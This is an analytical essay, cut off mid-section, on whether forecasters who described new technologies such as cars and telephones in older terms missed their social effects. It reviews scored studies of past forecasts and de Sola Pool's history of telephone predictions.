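# Did forecasters who described new technologies in old terms miss the social changes that followed?

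## What the claim says and how it can be tested

New technologies are often first named after old ones, as when early cars were called "horseless carriages". Many people expected cars to succeed. In 1966 the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein gave those people credit, but said he knew of no writer of any kind who had foreseen how cars would change the way Americans courted. *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution* (Garson O'Toole, 2025) reprints the passage along with several like it.

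The claim assumes a causal link between the two halves of that story. On this account, people pictured a carriage without a horse, so they asked how it would improve on a carriage and concluded that it would be faster and need no hay. Thinking of it as a carriage gave them no reason to consider how it would affect teenagers. A similar story is told about the telephone, which some contemporaries described as a speaking telegraph.

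The general claim is that describing a new thing in old terms hides its social consequences. A testable version has two parts. The first is that forecasters who described a new technology in terms of the one it replaced or resembled (an incumbent category, for short) missed the social changes that followed more often than forecasters who described it in other terms. The second is that the description caused the difference. The first part can be tested by counting. The second is harder to test and can be false even if the first is true.

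Enough forecasts survive about the telephone, the automobile, electrification and the internet to test the claim. If it holds, people who now picture AI as a faster clerk or a cheaper call centre are likely to miss the social changes that follow.

### Where the claim comes from

The best-known version of the claim comes from the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan. "We look at the present through a rearview mirror," he wrote in *The Medium is The Massage* (1967), adding that people march backwards into the future. He also blamed much of the anxiety of the age on doing "today's job with yesterday's tools".

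That sentence is about how people see the present, but on other occasions McLuhan applied the idea to forecasting. In a 1966 speech, he called the prophets of change "always a rear-view oriented people" (McLuhan, 1966). In a December 1967 interview, which William Kuhns excerpts in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*, he said that "the ability to see ahead is zero in the human being". This is stronger than the claim and creates a problem for it, because if nobody can see ahead, people who choose fresher words see no better than people who say "horseless carriage", and the choice of words explains nothing. In 1979 McLuhan retracted the image. "I was wrong about the rear view mirror," he said, because a driver who looks into it sees the cars that are about to come up from behind. Although McLuhan is a good source for the slogan, his remarks are therefore weak evidence for the claim.

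The second source is the remark that a good science fiction story should "predict not the automobile but the traffic jam". It is usually attributed to Frederik Pohl, the science fiction writer and editor. The web developer Dave Rupert (2017), who used the remark as the title of a blog post, credits Pohl but cites no essay or interview, so the attribution remains unconfirmed. The idea can be traced more firmly to a 1953 essay, quoted by O'Toole, in which Isaac Asimov wrote that predicting an automobile in 1880 is easy, while it is "very hard to predict a traffic problem".

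Asimov's imaginary forecaster of 1880 has the right concept, an automobile, but still fails to predict the traffic. Asimov's point is that devices are easier to foresee than their consequences, not about the vocabulary forecasters use. Scientific American's *Science Fiction* makes the same complaint about the genre, calling it "particularly bad at predicting social, as opposed to technological, changes". Stories may not belong in the evidence at all, however. Westfahl (2009), in *Pitfalls of Prophecy*, points out that science fiction writers keep explaining that they explore possible futures and do not try to predict the real one. Counting their stories as failed forecasts would inflate the number of misses.

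The third source is a book, *Second-Order Consequences: A Methodological Essay on the Impact of Technology* (1969), by Raymond Bauer with Richard Rosenbloom and Laure Sharp. It came out of a grant that NASA gave the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 1962 to study how space exploration would affect American life. The Academy's *Space Exploration and Society* lists the project's other books, including *The Railroad and the Space Program: An Exploration in Historical Analogy* (1965). Ilkka Heiskanen, reviewing Bauer's book in Finnish in *Kirjallisuuden tarkastelua*, reports that the research plan emphasized historical and present-day analogies as a way to trace chains of cause and effect. Heiskanen thought that comparing space technology with the railway hardly counted as a theory or even a model. Still, the project used comparison with an old technology to find social effects, so it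 may not support the claim that such comparisons lead forecasters to miss them.

The claim people now repeat therefore combines ideas from three sources. McLuhan supplied the part about old concepts, the science fiction writers the part about missed consequences, and Bauer a name for those consequences. None of the three put the parts together and counted how often the claim held.

### First-order and second-order effects

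Suppose a family buys a car, and the trip to work drops from an hour to twenty minutes. The shorter trip is a first-order effect, the direct result of using a technology for its intended purpose. The family then notices that it could live ten miles further out, in a bigger house, and still get to work within the hour. When many families move further out, builders put up suburbs, shops follow their customers out of the city centre, and the roads fill up in the morning. These are second-order effects, which are changes in how people live, work or are governed that follow once many people have adapted to the first-order effect. When a set of these effects lastingly changes settlement, work, family life or institutions, the result is a social reorganization.

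Other writers distinguish first-order from second-order effects by intention. The economist Guy Black (1971), in *Technology Assessment*, defined first-order consequences as the objective of a program and second-order effects as its "unwanted and unlooked-for by-products". He was writing in the early days of technology assessment, the attempt to work out a technology's consequences before adopting it. Sadeh, writing about the Apollo program, also equates second-order effects with unintended ones.

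These definitions would undermine the test. If a second-order effect is by definition one that nobody looked for, then forecasters missed all of them, and no evidence could show otherwise. Defining them as unintended effects doesn't help, because people can foresee effects they don't intend, as a doctor does with a painkiller's side effects. Black also departs from the definition by counting lower welfare spending after a job-training program as a second-order consequence, although officials would welcome it and might even cite it to justify the program. Defining second-order effects by sequence, as those that come after people adapt, leaves open whether anyone foresaw them.

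Black is more useful on why such effects are hard to see. Analysts often look for them when even the first-order effects are poorly understood. Nobody has studied the relevant relationships, and statistics offices have not collected the figures, because nobody thought them important. Black's example is water power in New England. Anyone could see what an upstream dam would do to the neighbours downstream, and the law of riparian rights, which governs how the owners of a river's banks may use the river, protected them. The same law did nothing about bad working conditions and squalid housing in the industry that grew up on water power. These obstacles all come from missing knowledge, and they would hamper a forecaster who had the perfect word for a new machine as much as one who called it a carriage. Missing knowledge is therefore the obvious alternative to the claim that old terms led forecasters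 to miss social changes.

### Three questions for each forecast

Three questions help sort any forecast. In what terms did the forecaster describe the new technology? Did the forecaster predict any second-order effects? If so, were the predictions right in direction, size and date?

The 1892 prediction "Electric carriages will take the place of horses" describes the new technology in old terms twice, as a carriage and as a replacement for horses. It covers only what will replace what, so it includes no second-order effect. As a first-order forecast, it was right about the direction of change and eventually about its size, but it gave no date and was wrong about the motor for most of the following century.

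The forecaster who wrote the line about electric carriages got the vehicle roughly right but said nothing about what it would do to the country. The US Federal Highway Administration, which lists this prediction with others from the same year, concludes that the experts of the day had not foreseen, "even remotely", what would become of cars and highways. That looks unfair to the forecast of the vehicle itself, but it makes sense as a judgment about the social changes that followed.

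The first question will cause some disagreement, because the claim is about the comparison that organizes a forecast, and the label is only a clue to that comparison. A writer in 1900 might say "horseless carriage" only because that was the available noun, and still reason freely about what ordinary families would do with one. Another might use the modern word "automobile" but consider only how it would replace the horse.

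### The comparison the claim needs

A long list of people who used old terms and missed the social consequences is evidence for the claim only if they are compared with people who used other terms. The example below uses invented numbers to show why.

| 100 invented forecasts | Missed the second-order effect | Stated it correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described in old terms | 72 | 8 | 80 |
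| Described in other terms | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

In this invented population, forecasters who used old terms missed the social changes as often as those who didn't. The miss rate is 72 out of 80 for the first group and 18 out of 20 for the second, which is 90% for both. Someone who collects only the misses will find that 72 of the 90, or four in five, used old terms. That can look like evidence against old terms, but four in five of all the forecasts used them, and so did eight of the ten correct ones.

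Now suppose the second row had contained 8 misses and 12 correct statements. The miss rate would be 40% for forecasts in other terms and 90% for those in old terms, so the first part of the claim would be true. The 72 embarrassing quotations are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to test the claim without the second row, which nobody collects.

Heinlein's remark fails this test. Taken literally, it means that no writer foresaw the change in courting, which puts everybody in the left-hand column. If that is right, it counts against the claim, because writers missed the change whatever they called the car.

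The second row will probably also be small, because most people use a familiar comparison. If it held only 20 forecasts, two lucky guesses would lower the miss rate by ten percentage points, so a modest gap between the rows would be very weak evidence.

A large gap would be stronger evidence, but it would not show that the old terms caused forecasters to miss the social changes. In *Why Predictions Matter*, the introduction to a collection of early predictions about the internet, Anderson notes that people who predict the future of a new technology often hope to profit from it, while others hope that society will choose better if it knows what is coming. A salesman has good reason both to give the product a familiar name and to talk only about what it will do for the buyer. Sales forecasts could therefore fill the top left cell of the table even if the familiar name had not kept anyone from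 seeing the social changes.

### What distorts the record

The table counts all 100 forecasts, but real collections contain only those that people enjoyed enough to keep over the decades. That selection alone can produce a gap that the full set would not show.

In the first version of the table, old terms made no difference to the miss rate. Suppose that all 72 misses in old terms survive because they are funny, but only 2 of the 8 correct forecasts in old terms do, because a sober forecast that came true is dull. Suppose also that 6 of the 18 misses in other terms survive, along with both correct forecasts, because later readers admire forecasters who were right. The surviving record would then show a miss rate of 97% for old terms (72 of 74) and 75% for other terms (6 of 8), even though the rates were equal in the full set of forecasts.

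Editors contribute to this. In *It's tough to make predictions, especially about the future*, Peter Turchin describes a collection of predictions that *Popular Mechanics* printed between 1902 and 1969. The writer Gregory Benford compiled it with the magazine under the title *The Future That Never Was*, though it includes correct predictions such as microwave cooking.

Vague forecasts are a different problem, because a judge can score them either way. In 1982 the Institute for the Future prepared a report for the National Science Foundation on videotex, a service for reading text and making transactions on a screen at home. The institute expected 40% of American households to have two-way videotex by the end of the century. It also expected people to work at home and find friends through the network, and thought the two-party system might end.

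Kevin Kelly graded the report some thirty years later in The Technium's *The Binding Uncertainty of the Present*, and the best grade he could give was "KINDA". Some people did work from home. Online shopping was huge but still smaller than shopping in stores. The term "two-way" was ambiguous: in 1982 it meant customers replying to large content providers, and it left out the traffic among ordinary users that became the main development of the 1990s. Kelly argues more generally that almost any behaviour is already happening somewhere, so a forecast that something will happen can hardly fail if it gives no indication of how much. The question about size is meant to catch such forecasts.

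The videotex report also counts slightly against the claim, because it described the coming network as a combination of two older technologies and still listed several second-order effects.

Hindsight also biases the test, because people choose which effects count after they know what happened. When an old Asimov essay about the future went viral, *Who wouldn't want to live in someone else's utopia?* (The Appendix, 2014) attributed the essay's popularity partly to its apparent prediction of Google's cars and LED lights, and partly to readers who wanted those gadgets validated. People also pick misses in hindsight. Asimov judged forecasters of the car by whether they foresaw traffic, and Heinlein by whether they foresaw changes in courting. Somebody in 1900 could have foreseen suburbs, paved roads and the decline of the small-town store and still have failed both tests. The remedy is to choose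 the list of effects before reading the forecasts, or to score every effect a forecaster stated.

Finally, some of the quotations are not what the person said. O'Toole documents one from the literature that complains about bad prediction. In 2014 the writer Cory Doctorow credited the editor Gardner Dozois with saying that a science fiction writer's job was to notice the car and the movie theatre, anticipate the drive-in, and go on to predict the sexual revolution. O'Toole found that Dozois had actually written, in a 1972 anthology, that most science fiction could predict the car and some could predict the drive-in, but that stories able to predict what the drive-in would do to teenage sexual behaviour were "vanishingly rare". Doctorow's version turned a remark about what few stories manage into a job description, and replaced teenage sexual behaviour with the sexual revolution. Since a sentence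 can change this much in forty-two years while the original is in print, a quip from the 1870s that has no dated text behind it should not go into either row of the table.

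## How accurate past technology forecasts were when someone scored them

Collections of amusing quotations give a biased picture of past forecasts. A scored sample can avoid this bias by gathering forecasts under a stated rule, dull ones included, and judging each against what happened. Few such samples exist, and most of the people who made them wanted to know whether long-range forecasting is worth paying for. The results still bear on the claim about horseless carriages, because some of the samples separate forecasts about machines from forecasts about how the machines would change people's lives.

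### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

George Wise's sample comes closest to the period in which the telephone, the car and electric power spread. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with the outcomes. The sample contained 1,556 published predictions about social, economic and political change as well as technology, according to Armstrong (1980) in *The Seer-Sucker Theory*.

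Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on their way to coming true. That rule is generous, since a prediction from 1900 that was still only half fulfilled in the 1970s could count as a success. Even under this rule, predictions of a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself, by a wider gap than chance would easily produce. This evidence from many predictions supports Asimov's remark that a car is easier to predict than a traffic problem.

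Wise also found that forecasters' accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. Armstrong reads the same study as finding that people with experience in the relevant field did slightly better than outsiders. On either reading, expertise gave at most a small advantage. That fits the idea that forecasters missed social changes because nobody had the relevant knowledge. An electrical engineer in 1900 knew much more about motors than a journalist did, but neither knew what a family would do with an hour saved on washing.

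Wise also compared predictions that things would stay as they were with predictions of change, and found no significant difference in accuracy. If attachment to the present were a general handicap, the predictions of continuity should have done worse. But a person who says "horseless carriage" is predicting a change, so the comparison doesn't settle whether describing new technologies in old terms made forecasts less accurate.

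### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned forecaster, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, assessed the list after the century ended. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) explains that eight experts independently rated each item on a five-point scale: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

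About 45% of the forecasts passed. Direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business were among the four best-rated. The four worst-rated included human hibernation, which appeared on the list twice, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Accuracy varied widely between fields. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, while no other field got much above half. Albright attributes this to the trends behind computing, which were already visible in 1967. Machines were becoming more capable and cheaper every year, and forecasters could extrapolate from that. Few second-order effects have a similar trend to extrapolate from, which may be one reason they are hard to forecast.

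The list contains little else about social effects, because Kahn and Wiener compiled it as a list of innovations. Albright sorted the items into nine fields, according to a summary of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) on the Bell Labs site. The field closest to social effects is "Lifestyle", where half or fewer of the forecasts were right. Even those items don't necessarily describe a change in how people live. One of the forecasts on which the judges agreed least was about new techniques for keeping fit.

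### Why success rates run from 14% to 76%

Later studies scored more forecasts, or more recent ones, and their results differ so widely that the scoring rules need a close look.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used 16 documents, including *The Year 2000* and *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 report on population and resources. The documents contained 761 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and were precise enough to assess. Mullins's team managed to check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as successful if the event missed the predicted date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

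An earlier study that used the same ten-year window, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), found that about 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range forecasts.

Kott and Perconti (2018), two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a very different result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists scored the forecasts' accuracy from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76.

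Differences in the scoring rules explain much of the gap, though military forecasters may also be unusually good. Suppose someone in 1990 predicted a device for 2020 and it appeared in 2000. Under the 30% rule, the device had to appear between 2011 and 2029, so the forecast fails for being too cautious. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, it only had to exist by 2020, so the forecast succeeds in full. A tested system in any technologically advanced country was enough, even if no army had adopted it.

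They did this to judge forecasts of the technology separately from politics and war, which affect whether an army buys a weapon. But second-order forecasts are entirely about what people do with a technology, so their rule excludes such forecasts. They also left out their sources' forecasts about strategy and how armies would fight, although many of these struck them as "exceptionally prescient". That is only an impression, but it runs against the general pattern. As a result of these exclusions, none of the 81 forecasts is about a social effect.

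### Devices against effects

An example from Mullins suggests why effects should be harder to forecast. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. A second-order effect requires a further step, because people must rearrange their lives around flying cars after they become common. Someone forecasting that effect can be wrong at any of these steps, while someone forecasting only the device has to get only the first one right.

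The best modern test scored predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of people who had thought about the future but were not famous for having been right about it. He chose these three after a web search for the "Big Three" of science fiction. The consultancy Arb Research collected about a third of their nonfiction and scored every prediction it could find. Leaving out the fiction avoided the objection that stories are not forecasts. Leech (2022) sums up the result in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* as not great but not terrible.

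The scorers also noted whether each prediction was purely about what technology could do or about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives totals for all predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead and for the purely technological ones, so subtracting the second from the first gives the totals for predictions about the economy and culture. The table omits 69 predictions that the scorers called ambiguous.

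| Writer | Technology: right / wrong | Share right | Economy or culture: right / wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 / 4 | 73% | 12 / 25 | 32% |
| Clarke | 85 / 82 | 51% | 44 / 66 | 40% |
| Heinlein | 14 / 20 | 41% | 5 / 21 | 19% |
| All three | 110 / 106 | 51% | 61 / 112 | 35% |

All three writers did worse on the economy and culture than on technology. Heinlein did worst, with 5 right out of 26, although he had complained that no writer had foreseen what cars would do to courting. The gap is smallest for Clarke, who supplied most of the predictions, and Asimov's 73% is based on only 15. "Economy or culture" is also a wider category than second-order effects, since it would include a prediction that a machine would become cheap. Still, 199 of the 458 predictions fall into it, counting the ambiguous ones, which is far more social material than Albright or Kott and Perconti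 had.

Mullins's figures support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Economic forecasts succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 37% for technology forecasts. But many economic forecasts are about things like the growth of world output, which no single technology determines. More than half of the economic forecasts also came from scenario exercises, which succeeded 30% of the time across the whole sample, compared with 48% for extending a measured trend. The economy may be hard to forecast, or the people who forecast it may have used a poor method.

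Forecasts about people are not always worse. Population forecasts had the highest success rate of any subject in Mullins's sample, at 41%. A forecaster in 1970 knew how many children had been born and could estimate how many adults there would be in 1990. Kott and Perconti also describe a study in which forecasters in 1981 considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Guessing would have got about nine right, so this is good but far from overwhelming evidence that some institutional changes are predictable.

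Many social forecasts are too vague to score. Dan Luu, a blogger who graded the predictions of well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia, gave Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%, but could not put a figure on Alvin Toffler or John Naisbitt, who wrote largely about social change. In *Future Shock* (1970), a book about how people cope with rapid change, Toffler forecast that loose "adhocracies" would replace bureaucracies some time between 1995 and 2020, but it is hard to say what would count as that happening. Naisbitt wrote of a move from an industrial society to an information society, which Luu thought quite good as a general direction but impossible to mark right or wrong. Luu gives no separate score for social predictions, and the ones specific enough to grade may not be typical of the rest.

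### How careful scorers come to disagree

Kahn and Wiener's 45% has received two quite different verdicts. Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident. They had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list of a hundred innovations, which might mean only that they thought most of the items fairly likely. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That gives odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or a probability between 17% and 83%. If the first hundred were more likely than these, Kahn and Wiener must have put each of them above 83%, and fewer than half happened.

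Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were often overconfident, but thinks a success rate of 40 to 50% on interesting questions is respectable. He and Muehlhauser agree on the score, but Muehlhauser compares it with how confident the forecasters were, while Karnofsky compares it with how well one might expect anyone to do.

That second comparison needs a baseline, which is usually missing. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, an essay for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) points out that a forecaster can be right every time by predicting only easy things, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. Mullins concluded that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser, who had commissioned that study, isn't convinced by its version of an uninformed guess. The economist Bryan Caplan scores 100% in Luu's collection, mostly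 by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made bad ones.

Arb tried to deal with the problem by rating the difficulty of each prediction from 1 to 5. Clarke did better on the predictions rated 4 or 5, with 14 right out of 24, than on the whole set, with 129 right out of 277. Asimov also did slightly better on the difficult ones. Either they were at their best on hard questions, or hindsight affected the ratings. Hindsight is a real worry because Arb's label for the highest rating is "prescient", a word that people mostly use for predictions that came true. Arb also lowered the difficulty of one of Clarke's predictions to 3 after it had met the strictest standard in Karnofsky's first draft of the article, a change Karnofsky thinks is a mistake.

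Loose wording causes even more disagreement. Muehlhauser's 2019 essay quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" for retrieving information would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast was about right if wide access means thousands of people, but too early if it means hundreds of millions. Clarke predicted in 1964 that a person might one day conduct business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London. Karnofsky assumes that this refers to a business call and agrees with Arb that it came true, but a scorer who took it to mean that remote work would be just as productive could reasonably mark it wrong.

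Careful judges differ even when they follow the same instructions. Albright's eight experts varied greatly in how many of the hundred innovations they thought had occurred. Kott and Perconti asked their army scientists to score a forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Most scored it as entirely true, and one scored it as entirely false.

Scorers also have to decide how to treat hedged forecasts. Luu discarded Kaku's statements that something "may" happen, since they are true whatever happens. Kott and Perconti took statements that a technology might be available if research went well, rewrote them as flat predictions that it would be, and scored those. Hedges are common in writing about the future, so this choice alone could change a forecaster's record a good deal.

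Scores also depend on how much credit partly correct forecasts get. Kott and Perconti's average of 76% rises to 81% if every forecast that was at least half right counts as a success, and to 89% if a forecast only had to point towards research that still looks promising. Kaku's score rises from 3% to 6% if one half-right prediction gets full marks. The Wilson Quarterly's figure of about 80% for H. G. Wells's 1901 forecasts also includes those that were only partly right.

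Scorers disagree most about Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 115 correct predictions out of 147 and another 12 that were "essentially correct", for a total of 86%. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and arrived at 7%. Luu complains that Kurzweil and other futurists habitually round the facts up in their own favour. Two other assessments that Karnofsky cites fall in between. Of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Of those about 2019, 52% were plainly false. Because scores can depend this much on the scorer, it is safer to compare groups of forecasts within one study, as in the table above, than percentages from different studies.

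### What a success rate leaves out

All these scorers measured how many forecasts came true. Testing the claim about horseless carriages means measuring how many of the social changes somebody had forecast, which can give a very different result. A lenient judge would give the 1892 forecast about electric carriages a respectable score. Someone who made ten guesses about how cars would change family life and got three right would score only 30%, but would have foreseen much more of the social change.

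Kott and Perconti call changes that nobody predicted "false negatives". They didn't count these, and they consider this omission perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, one it shares with most of the literature.

None of these studies tests whether old terms made a difference either. Mullins recorded each forecast's method, subject, source, region and publisher, and how far ahead it looked. Fye and colleagues examined nine such attributes and found that only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Neither study recorded how the forecaster described the technology. Muehlhauser warns that such studies rarely permit firm conclusions about the causes of accuracy, since forecasters choose their own methods and subjects. Forecasters also choose their own wording, so a study that recorded it would have the same problem.

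Someone could still record whether each prediction described the technology in old terms. The predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would be a convenient place to start, since Arb has already collected and scored them. The comparison might not settle much. If one in five of the 173 scored predictions about the economy and culture avoided old terms, chance alone could move the success rate of those roughly 35 predictions by about 16 percentage points in either direction.

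## The telephone: what was predicted and what the companies expected

Two studies of the telephone offer more direct evidence on whether old terms misled forecasters. Ithiel de Sola Pool's *Forecasting the Telephone* (1982) collects predictions about it and compares them with what happened. Claude Fischer's *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité* (1990) examines what telephone companies told their customers to use the telephone for.

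De Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, thought the industry's founders had seen remarkably far ahead. Fischer, a sociologist at Berkeley, thought the industry had misjudged its own product for decades. Both can be right, because de Sola Pool looked mainly at the network the founders planned and Fischer at the conversations people had on it.

### What people predicted

De Sola Pool and his colleagues used a method called retrospective technology assessment, which compares what contemporaries predicted about a technology with what happened. They read forecasts from 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, up to the Second World War. They wanted to know which forecasts were good, which went wrong, and why. The forecasters included the men who built the system as well as journalists, historians and sociologists.

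Forecasters often discussed the telephone's social effects. Elon University's summary of the forecasts recorded in the book lists expectations that the telephone would help democracy and grassroots organizers, let people move out of cities, take business from the post office and change how armies fought. In 1881 the magazine Scientific American forecast a "kinship of humanity", according to Graham Rayman, who surveyed the period's predictions. Other people feared that the wires carried germs. These forecasts contradict the usual story that people of the time thought about the device and forgot the consequences, though many of them didn't include the size or date of the consequence they predicted.

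De Sola Pool had a low opinion of most of the forecasters. He found it disturbing that historians, social scientists and journalists, whom one might expect to study the telephone's social effects, had produced very few significant forecasts or analyses of them. The founders of the telephone business impressed him far more.

### Bell's letter of 1878

In March 1878 Bell wrote from London to the investors behind a new English telephone company. A telephone line then usually joined two fixed points, such as a merchant's house and his warehouse. Bell imagined a network of telephone wires like the gas and water mains already under city streets, with a branch to each house, shop and factory. The wires would meet at a central office, where somebody could connect any two buildings. He admitted that nobody could build this yet.

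He then predicted that wires would one day "unite the head offices of the Telephone Company in different cities". The historian Richard John (2005), in *Telephomania*, points out how bold this was. The first telephone exchange, in New Haven, Connecticut, was only about three months old, and a call could travel about twenty miles.

The letter fits poorly with the claim that old terms hide the future. Bell described the telephone network as a kind of gasworks, which helped because a gas company already had the feature he needed, a main with branches to every customer. He also contrasted the telephone with the telegraph, stressing that anyone could use a telephone without the trained operator a telegraph needed.

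The letter is also a weaker social forecast than its reputation suggests. It describes what the system would look like and who could reach whom, but includes little about how people would live with it. It gives no date, and John reports that as late as 1941, 98% of American telephone calls stayed within a single state.

De Sola Pool attributes the founders' success to the fact that the best forecasters considered the technology and the market together. Bell and his backers were raising money, so they had to ask what engineers could build and who would pay for it. Forecasters who considered only one of the two did worse. In 1891 John Carty, later chief engineer of AT&T, the company that came to run most American telephone service, wrote that only the curvature of the earth need limit telephones without wires. His prediction was good on the technology but did not cover what people would use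 such telephones for.

William Preece of the British Post Office made the opposite mistake when he said in 1878 that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messengers and errand boys. His argument about the market would make sense if a telephone did the same job as an errand boy, but a telephone lets two people hold a conversation, which an errand boy can't do.

John distrusts the praise for the founders. De Sola Pool credited them with a "remarkable record of prescience", and John counts him among the "triumphalists", who tell the story from the point of view of the men who came to run AT&T. Bell had no part in organizing that company. Gardiner Hubbard, who secured Bell's patents and designed the early business, told the president of the Bell company in 1889 that most calls would stay regional for the foreseeable future, because three-quarters of telegraph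 and postal traffic moved within a hundred miles. Until his death in 1897 he expected the long-distance telephone to supplement the telegraph without replacing it.

Hubbard's record looks better if we judge his two forecasts separately. By reasoning from the telegraph, he was about right on the volume of traffic for the next half-century, but the same comparison probably encouraged his mistake about the telegraph's own future. John's wider criticism still stands, since people remember Bell's letter partly because his side won, and rival promoters whose plans failed were less likely to be listed as visionaries.

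### Crime, privacy and loneliness

Some writers expected the telephone to defeat crime, and others expected it to help criminals. De Sola Pool noted that the hopeful forecasts came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or law enforcement experts. Police and swindlers both took up the telephone, so each side could point to supporting cases, but neither had said whether it would help police or criminals more.

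Forecasts about privacy were similarly divided. Smithsonian's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* (2016) quotes a London writer of 1897 who feared that people would soon be "transparent heaps of jelly to each other". The worry had a basis, since operators could listen in, as could neighbours on a party line, a wire shared by several households. Elon University also notes gains in privacy, since people could exchange information without putting it in writing, and a call could replace an unexpected visit.

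Optimists expected the telephone to create new communities and reduce isolation. In 1891 one observer wrote of "neighborship without propinquity", meaning neighbours who don't live near each other, a phrase that reappears in *Technology developement & Community*. Pessimists feared the opposite. In 1926 the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic fraternal organization, asked whether the telephone was breaking up home life and the old practice of visiting friends. Smithsonian reports that by the middle of the century, studies found no sign that it had eroded social contact, and some found that people with telephones wrote more letters than people without. This is weak evidence that telephones led people to write more, because households with telephones were richer on average and probably had more people to write to.

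Insiders could be as wrong as anyone when they tried to predict anything beyond the market. In 1907 Carty predicted that a world telephone system would require a common language and join everyone into one brotherhood, but the First World War started seven years later.

### Skyscrapers and suburbs

The forecasts about cities seem to contradict each other most sharply. Some people said the telephone would concentrate business in city centres, and others said it would let everybody leave. De Sola Pool thought both had happened.

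Before the telephone, a manufacturer usually kept the office beside the factory because instructions had to be carried on foot. With a telephone line, the manager could move downtown, near the bankers, lawyers and customers he wanted to see in person, and still run the factory. De Sola Pool (1980) writes in *Communications Technology and Land Use* that telecommunications at the turn of the century separated offices from factories and so concentrated offices downtown.

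A tower full of offices sends out thousands of messages a day. Without telephones, the messengers would have needed so many lifts that little floor space would have been left to rent. Rayman found that experts on urban politics were crediting the telephone with the skyscraper as early as 1902, and the journalist Herbert Casson did the same in *The History of the Telephone* in 1910.

By the middle of the century telephones were almost everywhere and the service was more flexible, so offices and the people who worked in them could leave the centre too. Downtown's success gave them a reason to go. According to Varnelis's *Towers of Concentration, Lines of Growth*, the rapid growth of the business core led to congestion, and secondary business districts then drew trade away. Cabinet's *Centripetal City* adds that the crowded core depended on dispersal from the start, because it could become so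 dense only once commuter railways and telephones had let homes and factories move out.

The telephone therefore had what the geographer Jean Gottmann called a "dual impact" (quoted in Moss 1998, *Technology and Cities*). It made distance matter less, and how people used that freedom depended on land prices, transport and whom they wanted to meet. A forecaster in 1900 could have predicted either concentration or dispersal and later found support, in the Manhattan of 1930 or the suburbs of 1960. A testable forecast would have had to state what would move, in which direction and when. Casson, more careful than most, wrote that whether the telephone did more to concentrate population or to scatter it was "a question that has not yet been examined".

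De Sola Pool conceded that transport had shown every one of these trends at the same time, so the telephone's own share is hard to isolate. "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction," he wrote in a passage that American Heritage reprinted in *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*. *The Effect of Information and Communication Technologies on Urban Structure* (2007) reports robust evidence that more telephone lines per person make the sizes of cities more alike, which spreads economic activity more evenly between them. The finding doesn't show whether offices within one city cluster or scatter, so it doesn't help settle the argument about skyscrapers and suburbs.

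De Sola Pool ended his 1980 article with a forecast of his own. He expected an energy shortage, with high energy prices pushing people back into dense cities, though better telecommunications could offset that pressure. Oil prices collapsed in 1986. His reasoning about the telephone may have been sound, but his forecast also depended on energy prices, which were outside his field.

### A faster telegraph

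The telegraph comparison has the worst reputation of all those people made, partly because of a fake quotation. In a much-repeated memo, a Western Union committee rejects Bell's patents and calls his device hardly more than a toy. Wondermark's *True Stuff* shows that the memo is fabricated. No newspaper between 1876 and 1900 mentions it, and no document from before 1950 contains its text. Its supposed recipient, Chauncey Depew, was a railroad lawyer who did not join Western Union's board until 1881.

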